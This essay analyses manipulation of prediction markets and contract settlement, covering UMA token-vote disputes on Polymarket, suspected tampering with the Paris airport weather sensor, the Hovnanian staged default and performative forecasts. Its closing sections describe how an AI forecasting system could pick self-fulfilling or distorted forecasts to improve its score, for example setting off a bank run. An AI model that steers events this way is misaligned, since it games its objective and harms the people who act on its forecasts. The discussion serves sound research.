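Polymarket can also give the token holders a strong hint about how to vote. In late May 2026 Strategy, formerly MicroStrategy, sold 32 bitcoin. Polymarket users had bet on whether it would sell any by 31 May, and the company disclosed the sale on 1 June. Bitcoinist's *Polymarket Users Cry Foul After $85 Million Bet On MicroStrategy's Bitcoin Sale* (2026) reports that Polymarket posted a note saying that confirmation after the deadline did not qualify. Traders who had bought Yes replied that the rules concerned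 the date of the sale, not the announcement. No contracts were trading at 99.8 cents before the token holders had voted, so traders evidently had little doubt that the vote would follow the note.

The penalty is only 0.1%, which limits how much of this it can explain. A voter who cares about the truth can afford to lose that much, and so can a voter who has bet $50,000 on the false answer, since the bet matters far more to them than the penalty.

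### Who proposes and who votes

Few people take part in these decisions. On Polymarket's newest contracts, Nechepurenko counted 27,378 proposals from 89 blockchain addresses in November 2025. The busiest address accounted for 45% of them, and the top five for 71%. One person can use several addresses, so there may be fewer than 89 proposers.

Votes are also concentrated. Mint's *The mysterious crypto judges who settle polymarket disputes*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal investigation from May 2026, found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes in most disputes. Most voters are anonymous. Some token holders delegate their votes to a committee run by a startup called UMA.rocks, which accounted for 8% of the votes in recent disputes. Some traders watch the committee's votes to predict how others will vote.

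No rule prevents these people from voting on their own bets. The Journal's reporters linked at least 60% of active voters to Polymarket accounts. At least one voter had money on the outcome in more than 300 disputes over the previous year, nearly one in five. These voters had a conflict of interest, but the figures don't show that it changed any rulings. A voter with a few hundred tokens and a small bet will almost never decide a ruling, and voters may hold bets on both sides.

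One voter, known on Discord as Scout, told the Journal that he routinely bet on disputed contracts while voting on them. UMA.rocks had dismissed him from its committee in April over allegations of earlier market manipulation. He denied manipulating markets or pushing for plainly wrong results, and argued that conflicted voters do better work because voters with no money at stake spend "five minutes max" on a dispute. Conflicted voters may put in more effort, but someone who has bought Yes contracts has a reason to look harder for evidence of Yes than of No, so more research does not necessarily make the vote fairer.

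DL News looked at a different group, the members of a Discord channel for Polymarket traders. Wallets belonging to prominent members had won thousands of dollars in disputed markets and rarely lost. One member, Kylasa, was among the ten biggest winners in seven disputed markets. Kylasa denied wrongdoing, and DL News could not verify claims that the group was gaming the system. Traders who read contract rules closely would also be likely to win when a dispute depends on those rules.

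A spokesman for Risk Labs, the foundation that oversees UMA, told the Journal that it had never seen credible evidence of manipulation and that the complaints came from a few losing traders.

### The Ukraine mineral deal

In March 2025 people had traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. On 25 March, according to ChainCatcher, President Trump said he expected to sign such a deal soon. Nobody had signed anything, but the chance implied by the price of Yes rose from 9% on 24 March to 100% a day later (CoinDesk, 2025).

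In between, somebody proposed Yes, others disputed it, and the token holders upheld the proposal. With a week left before the deadline and no agreement, an honest voter could easily have voted "too early". Liu and colleagues use the case as their main example of a failed settlement because the ruling contradicted public evidence that anyone could check.

Suspicion fell on a token holder called BornTooLate.eth, who had voted Yes. Boorghani's *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker*, a repost of a CoinDesk story, puts this holder's stake at about 1.3 million tokens, one of the five largest. *Governance Attack Strikes Polymarket* (2025) relays a claim by the news account Wu Blockchain that one holder cast 5 million tokens, or 25% of the votes, through three accounts. Even if this higher figure is correct, an answer needs 65% of staked tokens, so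 many other voters must also have chosen Yes.

Polymarket conceded that the market had resolved too soon, according to Cryptonewz (2025), which republished CoinDesk's story. It promised clearer rules but denied that this was a "market failure" that would entitle the losers to refunds. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds* quotes Polymarket's admission that the result went "against the expectations of our users". Traders who had bought No lost their money even though the facts supported No.

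The Journal reports that Polymarket has overruled UMA on rare occasions. One disagreement, listed on CoinDesk's *Uma Protocol* page, was over whether Barron Trump had been involved in a cryptocurrency called DJT. Nearly all the token holders who voted thought he probably had not, but Polymarket called it "conclusive" that he had. A manipulator must therefore allow for the chance that Polymarket will intervene, though it did not in March 2025.

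#### Was it an attack for profit?

Nobody seriously disputes that the ruling was wrong on the facts, but the motive is much less clear. Wu Blockchain's post described a wealthy holder who manipulated the vote and profited, but CoinDesk's story called it a very unprofitable trading strategy. According to the repost, the biggest winner in the market made about $55,000, while BornTooLate.eth's tokens had cost more than $2 million and taken over a year to gather.

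That comparison overstates the cost. The holder still had the $2 million in tokens after the vote and could use them to earn rewards and vote on the next question. If Yes had lost, the penalty on 1.3 million tokens would have been 1,300 tokens, worth a little over $2,000. The larger danger for an attacker is that traders lose faith in UMA and the token's price falls. Liu and colleagues call this an indirect deterrent, and note that its size does not depend on how much someone can gain from a particular market. Still, the long accumulation is evidence against anyone having bought the tokens for this one bet.

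Another version that circulated on X offers a less sinister explanation, based on how the votes work. In it, voters had submitted their encrypted votes for Yes before Polymarket published a late clarification of the rules. They could no longer change those votes, only reveal or withhold them, and withholding a vote carries the same penalty as losing. According to this account, they revealed Yes to avoid the penalty. The source is weak, but if the account is true, the incentives alone could have produced the false ruling, without anyone trying to steal anything. UMA's supporters told CoinDesk that there had been no attack and that the system had worked as intended.

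Either explanation supports the case that rulings are easy to change. If a large holder swung the vote on purpose, a minority of the tokens was enough to sway the other voters. If nobody did, a future manipulator might get the same result by convincing voters early on that Yes will win.

### Zelenskyy's suit

Three months later, the much larger market on Zelenskyy's suit, with $237 million in trading according to Bitcoinist, also ended in a vote. Traders proposed both Yes and No at different times, and other traders disputed both, so the question of whether his outfit at the NATO summit counted went to the token holders, who ruled No.

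Those who had bet on Yes could cite press reports that called the outfit a suit. If the question was what an ordinary person would call it, these reports were good evidence.

The other side had two arguments. First, the contract required a consensus of credible reporting, so even many articles calling the outfit a suit might not be enough if others avoided the word. Second, an earlier market had resolved No when Zelenskyy wore something similar, and traders who had relied on that precedent would have had reason to complain if the same kind of jacket had counted as a suit a few weeks later.

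A voter could therefore think Zelenskyy was wearing a suit and still vote No in good faith, because the rules concerned what credible reports agreed on. The precedent also gave voters reason to expect others to vote No, and so a financial reason to do the same, whatever they thought of the jacket. Outsiders can't tell which motive was behind a No vote.

The losing traders' complaints about the vote have some basis, but they do not show that anyone paid for votes or voted against their own reading of the rules. The mineral deal is better evidence that a vote can go against the facts. The suit shows how much money can depend on a question that the facts do not clearly answer.

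The suit market also shows that a question can be open to both kinds of manipulation. Zelenskyy could have ended the argument by putting on a matching suit and a tie, and somebody on his staff might have persuaded him to. Almost none of the people who had bet on the market could reach him or his staff, but all of them could argue with the voters on Discord.

### How often people dispute a ruling

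People who think resolution attacks are rare can cite Nechepurenko's count of disputes. He found 1,604 in 159,447 proposals up to the end of November 2025, or about 1%. Of these, 253 concerned a proposal made after a reset, the kind of dispute that can send a question to the token holders. That is fewer than two in every thousand proposals, in line with a Polymarket spokeswoman's statement that 0.2% of contracts reach a vote.

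Most disputes also look innocent. More than half of the votes that Liu and colleagues collected, 1,792, ended in "too early", against 823 for Yes, 640 for No and 68 for "unknown". Someone who proposes an outcome too early and loses a $750 bond has not stolen anything, and in these cases the voters stopped the mistake. The voters do not seem to rule at random in the other cases either, since the best AI model that Wen and colleagues tested agreed with the final ruling in 232 of 259 disputed markets.

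Polymarket can also add a clarification to a market's rules before an unclear rule causes trouble. Voters are supposed to take the clarification into account, and it must not change the question's basic intent. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications by market creators, covering 1,350 of 185,550 questions. Some applied to more than one request because the question had been reset, so there were 1,711 pairs of a clarification and a request. In 1,426 of these pairs (83%), the clarification came after the request had opened but before anyone had proposed an answer, and in another 58 it came before the request.

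Nechepurenko also reports that, among questions that had settled, more than 99.7% of first proposals on the newest contracts matched the final answer between September and November 2025. A rate this high is close to automatic and is not strong evidence of accuracy, because a proposal that nobody disputes becomes the final answer whether or not it is true.

### Where the disputes gather

However, a manipulator does not pick questions at random. Mahrous and Di Pietro's figures imply that the average disputed market had about 30 times as much trading as the average undisputed one. Wen and colleagues put the total traded in disputed markets at $972 million by October 2025. The suit market alone would account for more than a fifth of that.

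Some of this pattern is harmless, since large markets have more people watching them and public disputes attract traders who want to bet on the ruling. But the pattern also makes the 1% rate a poor guide to the questions that matter most to a thief, because the rate may include many questions that nobody tried to manipulate.

For each of 3,029 disputed markets, Liu and colleagues compared the money held in open contracts at the time of the dispute, their measure of what a false ruling could gain, with the value of the staked tokens needed to control the vote. The possible gain was larger in 24 markets. An attacker would seldom own every contract on the losing side, so the true gain would usually be smaller than their measure. But an attacker who wins the vote keeps the tokens, so the true cost would also be smaller, and the other 3,005 markets may be less safe than they look in this comparison.

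Premature proposals that look innocent may also be attacks. The mineral deal began with a premature proposal. If the voters had decided correctly, it would now be among the 1,792 votes that ended in "too early", indistinguishable from an impatient trader's mistake. Failed attacks of this kind would make the statistics look more reassuring.

Polymarket's newer contracts open the request when they set up the question, so a clarification that comes after the request may reach people who have already bought under the old wording. In the Strategy market, one sentence from the platform all but decided where the money went. Someone who can influence whoever writes such a clarification may not need to win a vote. Nechepurenko's records show when clarifications appeared, but not whether any of them changed a result.

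The reply's claim about vague wording has weaker support than its claim about money. It fits the famous cases, where "permanent", "suit" and "sold by 31 May" could each be read in more than one way. But the rule text alone barely helped Wen and colleagues' models predict disputes, and sport, where one might expect the clearest rules, was the largest category of disputed events in their data, at 31.5%.

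By the time of the Journal's article in May, Polymarket users had disputed more than 1,150 bets in 2026, more than in all of 2025. Trading had also grown very quickly over the same period, so a given question may not have become more likely to end in a dispute.

These counts omit false proposals that nobody challenges. To dispute one, a trader with $300 at stake has to notice it within two hours and risk $750. Perhaps nobody would do so on a question like the Millbrook Bridge, with a few hundred dollars of trading and no reporters at the barriers. An unchallenged error there matters little to traders, who could win almost nothing, but more to a forecaster whose score counts every question equally. To learn how often this happens, somebody would have to check a sample of undisputed rulings against the evidence.

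## The case that two kinds are not enough

Checking a ruling against the evidence only helps if the evidence is sound. Suppose someone with a login to the county's website posts a notice on 30 June that the Millbrook Bridge has reopened. The barriers stay up, but the rules name the website as the source, so the resolver answers Yes. The person has falsified the evidence without changing the event or putting any pressure on the resolver.

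Suppose a market resolves Yes if one lane each way is open to private cars before midnight. At 11.55 p.m., contractors pull the barriers aside, let one car across in each direction and put the barriers back for another month. Yes is correct, but anyone who had used the market's price to plan a commute would still feel cheated.

Cases like these are the main reason to think two kinds of manipulation are too few. Posting the false notice is *measurement tampering*, which means corrupting the instrument or record that an honest resolver relies on. Opening the bridge for five minutes is a *staged event*, which really happens but only to satisfy the wording.

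### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport

Polymarket offers bets on the highest temperature in Paris each day, with separate contracts for different temperatures. Until mid-April 2026, it settled these bets using a single weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. The station belongs to Météo-France, the national forecasting office.

On the evening of 6 April, the temperature at the station rose by four degrees in 12 minutes and fell back five minutes later, according to Clubic's *L'arnaque la plus improbable de 2026* (2026). *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets* (Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, 2026) reports that it reached 22°C after averaging 18°C that afternoon. On 15 April, the station recorded 18.8°C in the late afternoon and the temperature began to fall, then jumped from 16.9°C to 21.9°C in 12 minutes while the humidity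 dropped sharply, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). Each spike produced the day's highest reading and so decided which contracts paid.

The best-documented bet is from 15 April. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that a trader called xX25Xx staked $119 and made a $21,398 profit. The Polymarket data that Insurance Journal cites show a bet *against* 18°C being the day's highest temperature, though some accounts describe it as a bet on 22°C. If each winning contract paid $1, the trader bought about 21,500 of them at roughly half a cent each, so other traders were more than 99% sure that the day's peak had passed.

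A bet against 18°C was also the easiest one to win with a heater, because it pays the same whether the reading reaches 20°C or 25°C. Winning a bet on exactly 22°C requires getting the reading to stop there.

DL News' *Polymarket bettors bag big win betting on the weather* describes an account less than a month old that bet $735 on 21°C in Paris for 6 April and won nearly $14,000. The account made another $2,200 by betting against 18°C. Bets on the two days totaled about $1.4 million, and each day drew more than twice the usual amount for Paris temperatures that month.

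#### The evidence for tampering, and the evidence against anyone in particular

There is strong evidence that somebody interfered with the sensor. Bubblemaps, a French analytics firm, found that no other station in the area recorded the spike of 15 April. The meteorologist Ruben Hallali told DL News that a portable heat source held near the sensor's housing for a few minutes could raise the reading by several degrees without leaving an obvious trace. After its technicians inspected the station, Météo-France filed a complaint with the airport police based on the data and on "physical findings" about the instrument. Its spokesman declined to give details.

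The station was also easy to reach. Clubic, drawing on a visit by Le Monde reporters, describes a metre-high fence beside a public road, with no camera covering it. Weather enthusiasts and bettors first speculated that someone had used a hairdryer, and nobody has confirmed it.

The evidence against any particular trader is much weaker. Somebody usually holds the long-shot contract, so a lucky win proves little. xX25Xx's win is more suspicious because the bet was 20 times as large as that trader's typical one, and the account disappeared after meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. But an innocent winner might also delete their account if strangers were accusing them of fraud.

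Another trader, Jiuzhou, turned $500 into more than $3,000 by betting on 22°C the same day. That works out to at most about 17 cents a contract, far above the half-cent that xX25Xx paid. A trader could have paid that price without using a heater, either by buying while others still thought 22°C was possible or by seeing the reading start to climb and buying quickly.

ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a notice from France's gambling regulator, says the Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an investigation on 4 May and assigned it to OFAC, the French office for combating cybercrime. In mid-July the regulator still wrote only that sensors "may have been hacked". KultureGeek's *Polymarket saisit la justice pour contester son blocage en France*, from August, also calls the manipulation alleged. None of these reports names a suspect or mentions a charge. The offence in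 Météo-France's complaint, tampering with an automated data processing system, carries up to seven years in prison and a fine of €300,000, according to Ta Nea's *Polymarket* (2026).

On 19 April, Polymarket began using readings from another airport, Paris-Le Bourget. Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* (2026) says that the sensor moved, but the other reports agree that Polymarket switched to a different station. Ta Nea adds that Polymarket made no public announcement and did not reverse the payouts. People who had bet on 18°C for 15 April therefore lost, even though they had probably been right about the weather.

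#### Event, ruling or something else

If someone did heat the sensor, the act loosely counts as resolution manipulation under the working test. A fully informed, honest resolver would have put the day's high in Paris at about 18°C with or without the heater, but the heating led the contracts to pay out on 22°C.

The label fits badly, though, because everything around the resolver may have worked as designed. Bonds and votes can stop someone from misreporting what the station recorded. A trader who disputed the 22°C result would have been arguing against the source the contract named.

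One could also call it event manipulation, because the contracts depended on the highest temperature that the station recorded, and it did record 22°C. That reading may even have been accurate for the air around the sensor. On this view, the heater changed the temperature at the station just as last-second purchases changed the price in the five-minute Bitcoin contract.

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because buying Bitcoin is part of the market whose price the contract tracks, while using a hairdryer doesn't change the weather in Paris. Hallali told Insurance Journal that pilots and air traffic controllers rely on the station's data for take-offs, landings and the choice of runway. For them, a false 22°C would have been an error regardless of what the contract counted.

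So the same act can go under either heading, depending on how literally one reads the question, which is a good reason to give measurement tampering its own name. Measurement tampering also requires a different kind of access. The person with the heater only needed to get past a low fence, not to control the weather or hold any votes.

Nechepurenko's definitions also leave some doubt about the Paris case. He defines resolution manipulation as interference with the mechanism that turns evidence about the event into a payout, and heating a sensor gives that mechanism bad evidence without interfering with the mechanism itself. But he lists the origin of the evidence among the things an investigator of a ruling should examine, so he would probably classify the case as resolution manipulation.

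#### Blocked rain gauges and altered telegrams

Gamblers were tampering with weather records long before Polymarket. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The real-world consequences of gambling on the weather*, the historian Jamie Pietruska quotes a newspaper's view that rain betting in late 19th-century India left "no opportunity for cheating", because no one could make it rain and everyone could see whether it had. But gauges could be tampered with, and in 1871 the New York Times reported that speculators sometimes blocked the pipes.

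By the 1920s, American gambling syndicates were running lotteries on the official temperatures printed in newspapers. People offered government weather officials up to $1,000 to falsify the hourly record. In St. Louis, others altered the figures as messenger boys carried them to the newspapers, and the Weather Bureau asked editors to refuse any report with erasures on it. A bribed weather official resembles a bribed resolver, but he only recorded the temperature. The lottery's operators decided who had won, and they could apply their rules honestly to a falsified number.

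A news story can serve as a record too. Insurance Journal mentions an Israeli journalist who says Polymarket users pressured him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem. If a reporter gave in to such pressure, a resolver relying on press reports could reach a false answer in good faith.

### A default arranged to trigger the insurance

In the sensor case, the record was apparently false and the event had not changed. In late 2017, an investment firm and a homebuilder planned an event that would really happen and be recorded accurately, but would still lack what people had been betting on.

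A *credit default swap* is a form of insurance against a borrower's default. The buyer pays a regular fee, and if the borrower defaults, the seller pays the difference between the face value of the debt and what it is then worth. For $10 million of protection on debt that has fallen to 60 cents on the dollar, the seller pays $4 million. The buyer doesn't have to own any of the debt, so the swap can also be a bet on default.

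Such a contract needs a written definition of default. In the standard terms of the time, a "failure to pay" usually meant that at least $1 million in payments remained unpaid after a grace period. The definition applied regardless of why the borrower had not paid.

Hovnanian Enterprises was an American homebuilder with heavy debts. GSO Capital Partners, an investment firm that belonged to Blackstone, had bought swaps on it. The deal between them had several parts:

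- GSO would refinance some of Hovnanian's debt on better terms than the company could expect elsewhere.
- A Hovnanian subsidiary would acquire $26 million of the group's own notes, which paid 8% a year.
- Hovnanian would skip the interest due on those notes on 1 May 2018. Half a year's interest came to $1.04 million, just above the $1 million threshold.
- Hovnanian would issue new long-term notes at a low rate of interest. These would trade well below face value, and because the cheapest eligible debt sets the payout on a swap, they would make GSO's swaps worth more.

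Hovnanian would thus miss a payment that it could afford and owed to its own subsidiary. No outside lender would lose money on the skipped interest. The sellers of the swaps would pay GSO, which had in effect shared its expected winnings with Hovnanian through the cheap financing. In Nechepurenko's formula, the financing was K, the direct cost of the act, and it produced a Δq close to 1.

The tactic had worked before. In 2013 Codere, a Spanish gambling company, paid interest to its bondholders a couple of days late under an arrangement with GSO. The industry committee that rules on defaults declared a failure to pay, and the swaps paid out.

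This time a seller of swaps on Hovnanian, Solus Alternative Asset Management, sued to stop the deal, in a federal court in New York in January 2018. The judge declined to stop it, reasoning that damages could compensate Solus later if it won. In April, staff at the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American derivatives regulator, warned that manufactured defaults might be market manipulation. Hovnanian still skipped the payment on 1 May. At the end of the month, GSO and Solus settled and Hovnanian paid the interest before the grace period ran out, so the planned default never took effect. The court did not decide whether the plan was lawful.

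GSO's argument had some merit. The parties to these swaps were professionals who could read the definition, which contained no condition about motive. Sellers of swaps have sometimes lent money to struggling companies to delay a default, which also influences the event. But such a loan changes the company's ability to pay. Hovnanian's arranged default would have come with financing that made the company more able to pay its debts, while the swaps would have paid out as if it had become less able.

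The working test clearly classifies the plan as event manipulation. Without the deal, an honest resolver would have said that Hovnanian had not failed to pay. If the company had let the grace period expire, the same resolver would have had to say that it had failed to pay. The case is awkward because the event no longer corresponded to the risk that the contract was supposed to cover.

### Two remedies for the swaps

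The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the trade body that writes the standard contracts, responded by changing the definition of a failure to pay. Under its *2019 Narrowly Tailored Credit Event Supplement*, a missed payment counts only if it directly or indirectly results from, or results in, a deterioration in the borrower's creditworthiness or financial condition. The supplement also makes it harder to inflate the payout with debt issued at a steep discount.

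Hovnanian's skipped payment would probably fail the new test, since the company had the money and withheld it to get a favourable loan. But the word "indirectly" leaves room for argument. A buyer's lawyer could say that only a company in financial trouble would have agreed to such a bargain, so the missed payment resulted from its poor credit. ISDA issued guidance on how to read the condition, but somebody still has to decide each case.

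That job belongs to the Determinations Committees, which the industry set up in 2009 to give one answer for all the swaps on a borrower. A full committee has 15 votes, ten for dealers, mostly large banks, and five for investment firms. A ruling that a default has occurred needs 12 of the 15 votes (80%). If neither answer gets 80%, the question can go to three outside reviewers. If more than 60% of the committee favoured one answer, the reviewers must be unanimous to choose the other. If the split was closer, two of the three are enough.

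UMA's token vote needs only 65% agreement and sends deadlocked questions back to the same holders, whereas the committees send them to people who have not yet voted. Like UMA voters, committee members may have a stake in the outcome, because a bank or fund on the committee may hold swaps on the borrower in question. But the members are identifiable firms and the committees publish each member's vote, while most UMA voters are anonymous.

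The two remedies protect against different things. A committee can reject a false claim that a company has defaulted, but the Codere ruling had shown that it could do little about a genuine missed payment under the old definition. The supplement deals with the staged payment, but it gives the committee a harder question. Bank records can settle whether $1.04 million arrived on time, but deciding whether a company's finances have deteriorated takes some judgement. A rule that makes staging less useful can therefore increase the incentive to influence the ruling.

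### Words read out on an earnings call

Some contracts pay if a named person says a particular word. Near the end of a call with investors on 30 October 2025, Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had been following a prediction market on what the company would say. He then read out "Bitcoin, Ethereum, blockchain, staking and Web3". People had bet roughly $84,000 on such words on Kalshi and Polymarket.

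Nothing indicates that Armstrong had placed a bet. Unless he stood to gain, his list falls outside the definition of event manipulation and looks more like a joke about the market. It still shows how little effort staging an event can take. Armstrong needed a few seconds, whereas GSO had to arrange a refinancing. An honest resolver still had to answer Yes for every word he had spoken.

ISDA's solution would be hard to copy for a bet on whether someone will say "staking", because such a bet has hardly any purpose beyond the word. Lenders want default swaps as cover against borrowers who cannot pay, so ISDA could write that purpose into the definition. A platform could require that the word come up in the normal course of discussion, but the resolver would then have to decide what counts as normal, which is as open to dispute as what counts as a suit.

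### Which link was altered

On this view, the awkward cases become manageable once the record is treated as a separate link between the event and the ruling. Every question passes through all three links, and a scheme may alter more than one of them. A trader could heat a sensor and then use UMA tokens to vote down anyone who disputed the reading. Nechepurenko allows that a single sequence of trades can involve several channels, but he separates them because each calls for different evidence and a different remedy. In this example, investigators would need witnesses at the airport to establish the tampering and voting records to establish how the trader voted, and a better lock on the weather station would not stop the vote.

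The question also helps in judging a response. In Paris the weak point appears to have been the record, so a larger bond or more honest voters would have made no difference. Comparing the reading with those of nearby stations would have exposed the spike. Polymarket switched to Le Bourget, but the contracts still depended on one station. Market analyst Aakash Gupta, cited by Clubic, saw the move as replacing one exposed data point with another.

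Staged events fit the scheme less neatly. GSO and Hovnanian set out to alter the event, but the weakness was in the definition of default, which nobody had altered. Knowing which link the manipulator interfered with is therefore not always enough to find the defect. One also has to check whether the resolution criteria captured what the bettors cared about. This hardly makes staging a separate kind of manipulation, though, since the missed payment would have been as real as a missed penalty. The case for a separate category is stronger for measurement tampering.

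| Case | Link altered | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Paris temperatures, April 2026 | Record (suspected, not proven) | One poorly guarded station as the only source |
| Hovnanian swaps, 2017–18 | Event (staged, then abandoned) | A definition of default that ignored the reason for it |
| Coinbase's earnings call, 2025 | Event (no known bet by the speaker) | One person could decide the answer at no cost |
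| Five-minute Bitcoin contract, 2026 | Event | A single price reading at a known moment |
| Ukraine mineral deal, 2025 | Ruling (motive disputed) | A token vote that could go against public facts |
| Zelenskyy's suit, 2025 | None shown | Wording with two defensible readings |

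## When a forecast alone changes the event

A forecaster with enough readers may be able to change an event just by forecasting it, whereas the traders who pushed Bitcoin's price had to buy Bitcoin and GSO had to arrange a loan. If a respected forecaster announces that the Millbrook Bridge will almost certainly reopen by 30 June, shops may order stock for the summer, and the county may pay for a night shift rather than disappoint them, so the forecast would make the reopening more likely.

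A forecast that changes the probability of the event it predicts is a *performative prediction*. It becomes event manipulation when the forecaster states a probability chosen for its effect on the score rather than for its accuracy.

A published forecast is accurate only if it is still right after people have read it and reacted. Such a forecast is *self-fulfilling*, and mathematicians call it a *fixed point*. In 1954, Grunberg and Modigliani, and also Simon, proved to doubtful economists that such a forecast must exist, as Heitzig (2026) recounts in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*.

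There may be no accurate forecast if the public's reaction changes abruptly rather than smoothly as the forecast changes. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives an example in which officials order social distancing whenever the forecast chance of many Covid-19 cases is above 50%. The order always prevents a large number of cases, which would always occur without it. Any forecast above 50% is therefore followed by few cases, and any other forecast by many, so no forecast is accurate.

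### An accurate forecast with the worst score

Suppose that when the forecaster announces a probability p, the bridge's chance of reopening becomes

q = 0.2 + 0.6p

The only accurate forecast is the one where p and q are equal, which is 0.5. It also has the worst expected Brier loss:

| Announced probability | Resulting probability | Error | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
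| 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.2375 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.2375 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

If a forecaster announces p and the event then has probability q, the expected loss is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). Even an honest forecaster expects to lose the second term. Announcing 1 adds 0.04 to the first term but cuts the second from 0.25 to 0.16, so the forecaster expects a better score for a forecast that is wrong by 20 percentage points.

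The bridge example is a special case of a model in Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022). The probability moves from its original value towards the forecast, and a number α between 0 and 1 determines how far. For the bridge, α is 0.6 and the original probability is 0.5. Chan proves that if α is above zero, announcing the original probability is never the best choice under any strictly proper score, except when that probability is 0, 0.5 or 1.

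When a forecast has less influence on the event, the forecaster's best lie is smaller. If the original probability is 0.7 and α is 0.25, the forecaster does best by announcing 0.8, which raises the event's probability to 0.725 and lowers the expected loss from 0.21 to 0.205.

People can also react against a confident forecast, for instance when supporters of a candidate who seems certain to win stay at home. Chan models this as a pull on the event's probability towards 50%. In simulations with three common scores, the best-scoring forecasts were too extreme when the public followed the forecaster and too cautious when it reacted against confidence. But Chan counts any forecast other than the original probability as manipulation, which is too strict when the public reacts against confidence. If the original probability is 0.9 and the forecaster announces 0.9, the probability falls to about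 0.64. Announcing about 0.78 should not count as manipulation, because that forecast matches the probability that results from announcing it.

### How common the problem is, and how large

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) drops the assumption that the public reacts in one of two fixed ways. Its forecaster knows how every possible forecast would change the probabilities and wants only the best expected score. Whoever chooses the scoring rule does not know how the public will react.

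They prove that if the way an event reacts to the forecast is a smooth function drawn at random from a broad class, the best-scoring forecast has zero probability of being accurate, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1. With the Brier loss, for example, an accurate forecast has zero squared error, and moving it slightly adds almost nothing to that error. The same move has a larger effect on how predictable the event is, so a slightly inaccurate forecast in the right direction nearly always scores better.

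They also give an upper limit on the error. For a yes-or-no question under the Brier loss, the error is at most half the forecaster's influence. If raising the forecast by 10 points raises the event's probability by 1 point, the influence is 0.1 and the error is at most 5 points. In their simulations, the worst errors reached this limit for influence up to 0.5, where the limit is 25 points. Above 0.5, the worst error shrank because the event's probability follows the forecast so closely.

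Another simulation had five possible outcomes and 948 randomly generated reactions. The distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.10, on a scale where two forecasts that are certain of different outcomes are about 1.41 apart. These results are weak evidence about real forecasters, because the forecast alone determined the probabilities in the simulation, which gave the forecaster far more influence than almost anyone has.

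Sometimes more than one forecast is accurate. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. If it announces p, the probability of a run is

p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all accurate. The 10% and 90% forecasts have the same expected Brier loss, 0.09, so the score favors neither. Announcing that a run is certain is worse, but it scores better. By this formula, the announcement makes a run 94.6% likely and has an expected loss of 0.054, the lowest of any forecast. A system that chose its forecasts purely by expected score would therefore make this announcement and start the run.

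### Why an AI system might steer

A forecaster that only corrects its last forecast to match what happened would move towards the accurate forecast and miss the inaccurate one that scores better. In the bridge example, if it first announces 0.9, the event's probability is 0.74. If it then announces 0.74, the probability becomes 0.644, and its forecasts approach 0.5. The forecaster would have to compare the consequences of different forecasts to discover that announcing 1 scores better.

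*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) argues that an advanced language model might come to take the influence of its own forecasts into account. Developers train such a model on text from the past, which its forecasts could not have influenced, so training gives it no reason either to consider that influence or to ignore it. When somebody asks about next year, the model might work out how readers will respond to each possible answer and give the one most likely to come true.

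If investors trade on a model's stock forecasts, the model could predict a fall and be right because its forecast set off a wave of selling. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a powerful model would favour stable and predictable futures. Such futures need not be good, since dead people are easier to predict than living ones.

People might refuse to act on a forecast that led somewhere terrible, but Hubinger and colleagues argue that the model would then have an incentive to look for predictable futures that only seem good to its readers. Readers may also help bring about an outcome they all dislike. For example, each shareholder who expects the share price to fall is better off selling, and those sales push the price down.

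This argument depends on the model both recognising its own influence and choosing answers by how accurate they will be after that influence. Hubinger and colleagues consider this plausible and dangerous, but do not claim that models will generally behave that way. Hudson lists several ways in which it could happen without anyone intending it:

- A model might search through possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score, either because its developers built it to search or because it learned to during training.
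- Developers might train many models and keep the most accurate, which would favour any whose forecasts had made events more predictable. Competition between companies could have the same effect.
- A model trained only on past events might behave differently once it knows that its forecasts can affect the outcome.
- Future developers might build powerful models by some method other than today's gradual adjustments to reduce error.

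None of these comes with an estimate of how likely it is. In the experiments, Hudson deliberately let the training process account for how a forecast would change the decision. The experiments therefore test whether a remedy works and don't show that models learn by accident to steer decisions.

### Audits and altered scores

Chan considers an auditor who is more likely to catch a forecaster the further the forecast is from the true probability. In the example where the best forecast was 0.8 instead of 0.7, an expected penalty of 4.5 times the square of the misstatement would lower the best forecast to 0.71. A larger penalty brings it closer to 0.7 but never all the way, because the proper score still rewards a slight exaggeration.

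Chan therefore suggests giving every forecast the same score and relying on the audit to keep forecasters honest. The forecaster then gains nothing from a predictable event and can only lose by misreporting. But the auditor has to be able to recognise a misreport, and the outcome alone does not show whether an event had a 70% or an 80% chance. An investigator could demand a bank's internal documents to find out what its analysts believed. Chan concedes that it is unclear how an audit could penalise an algorithm.

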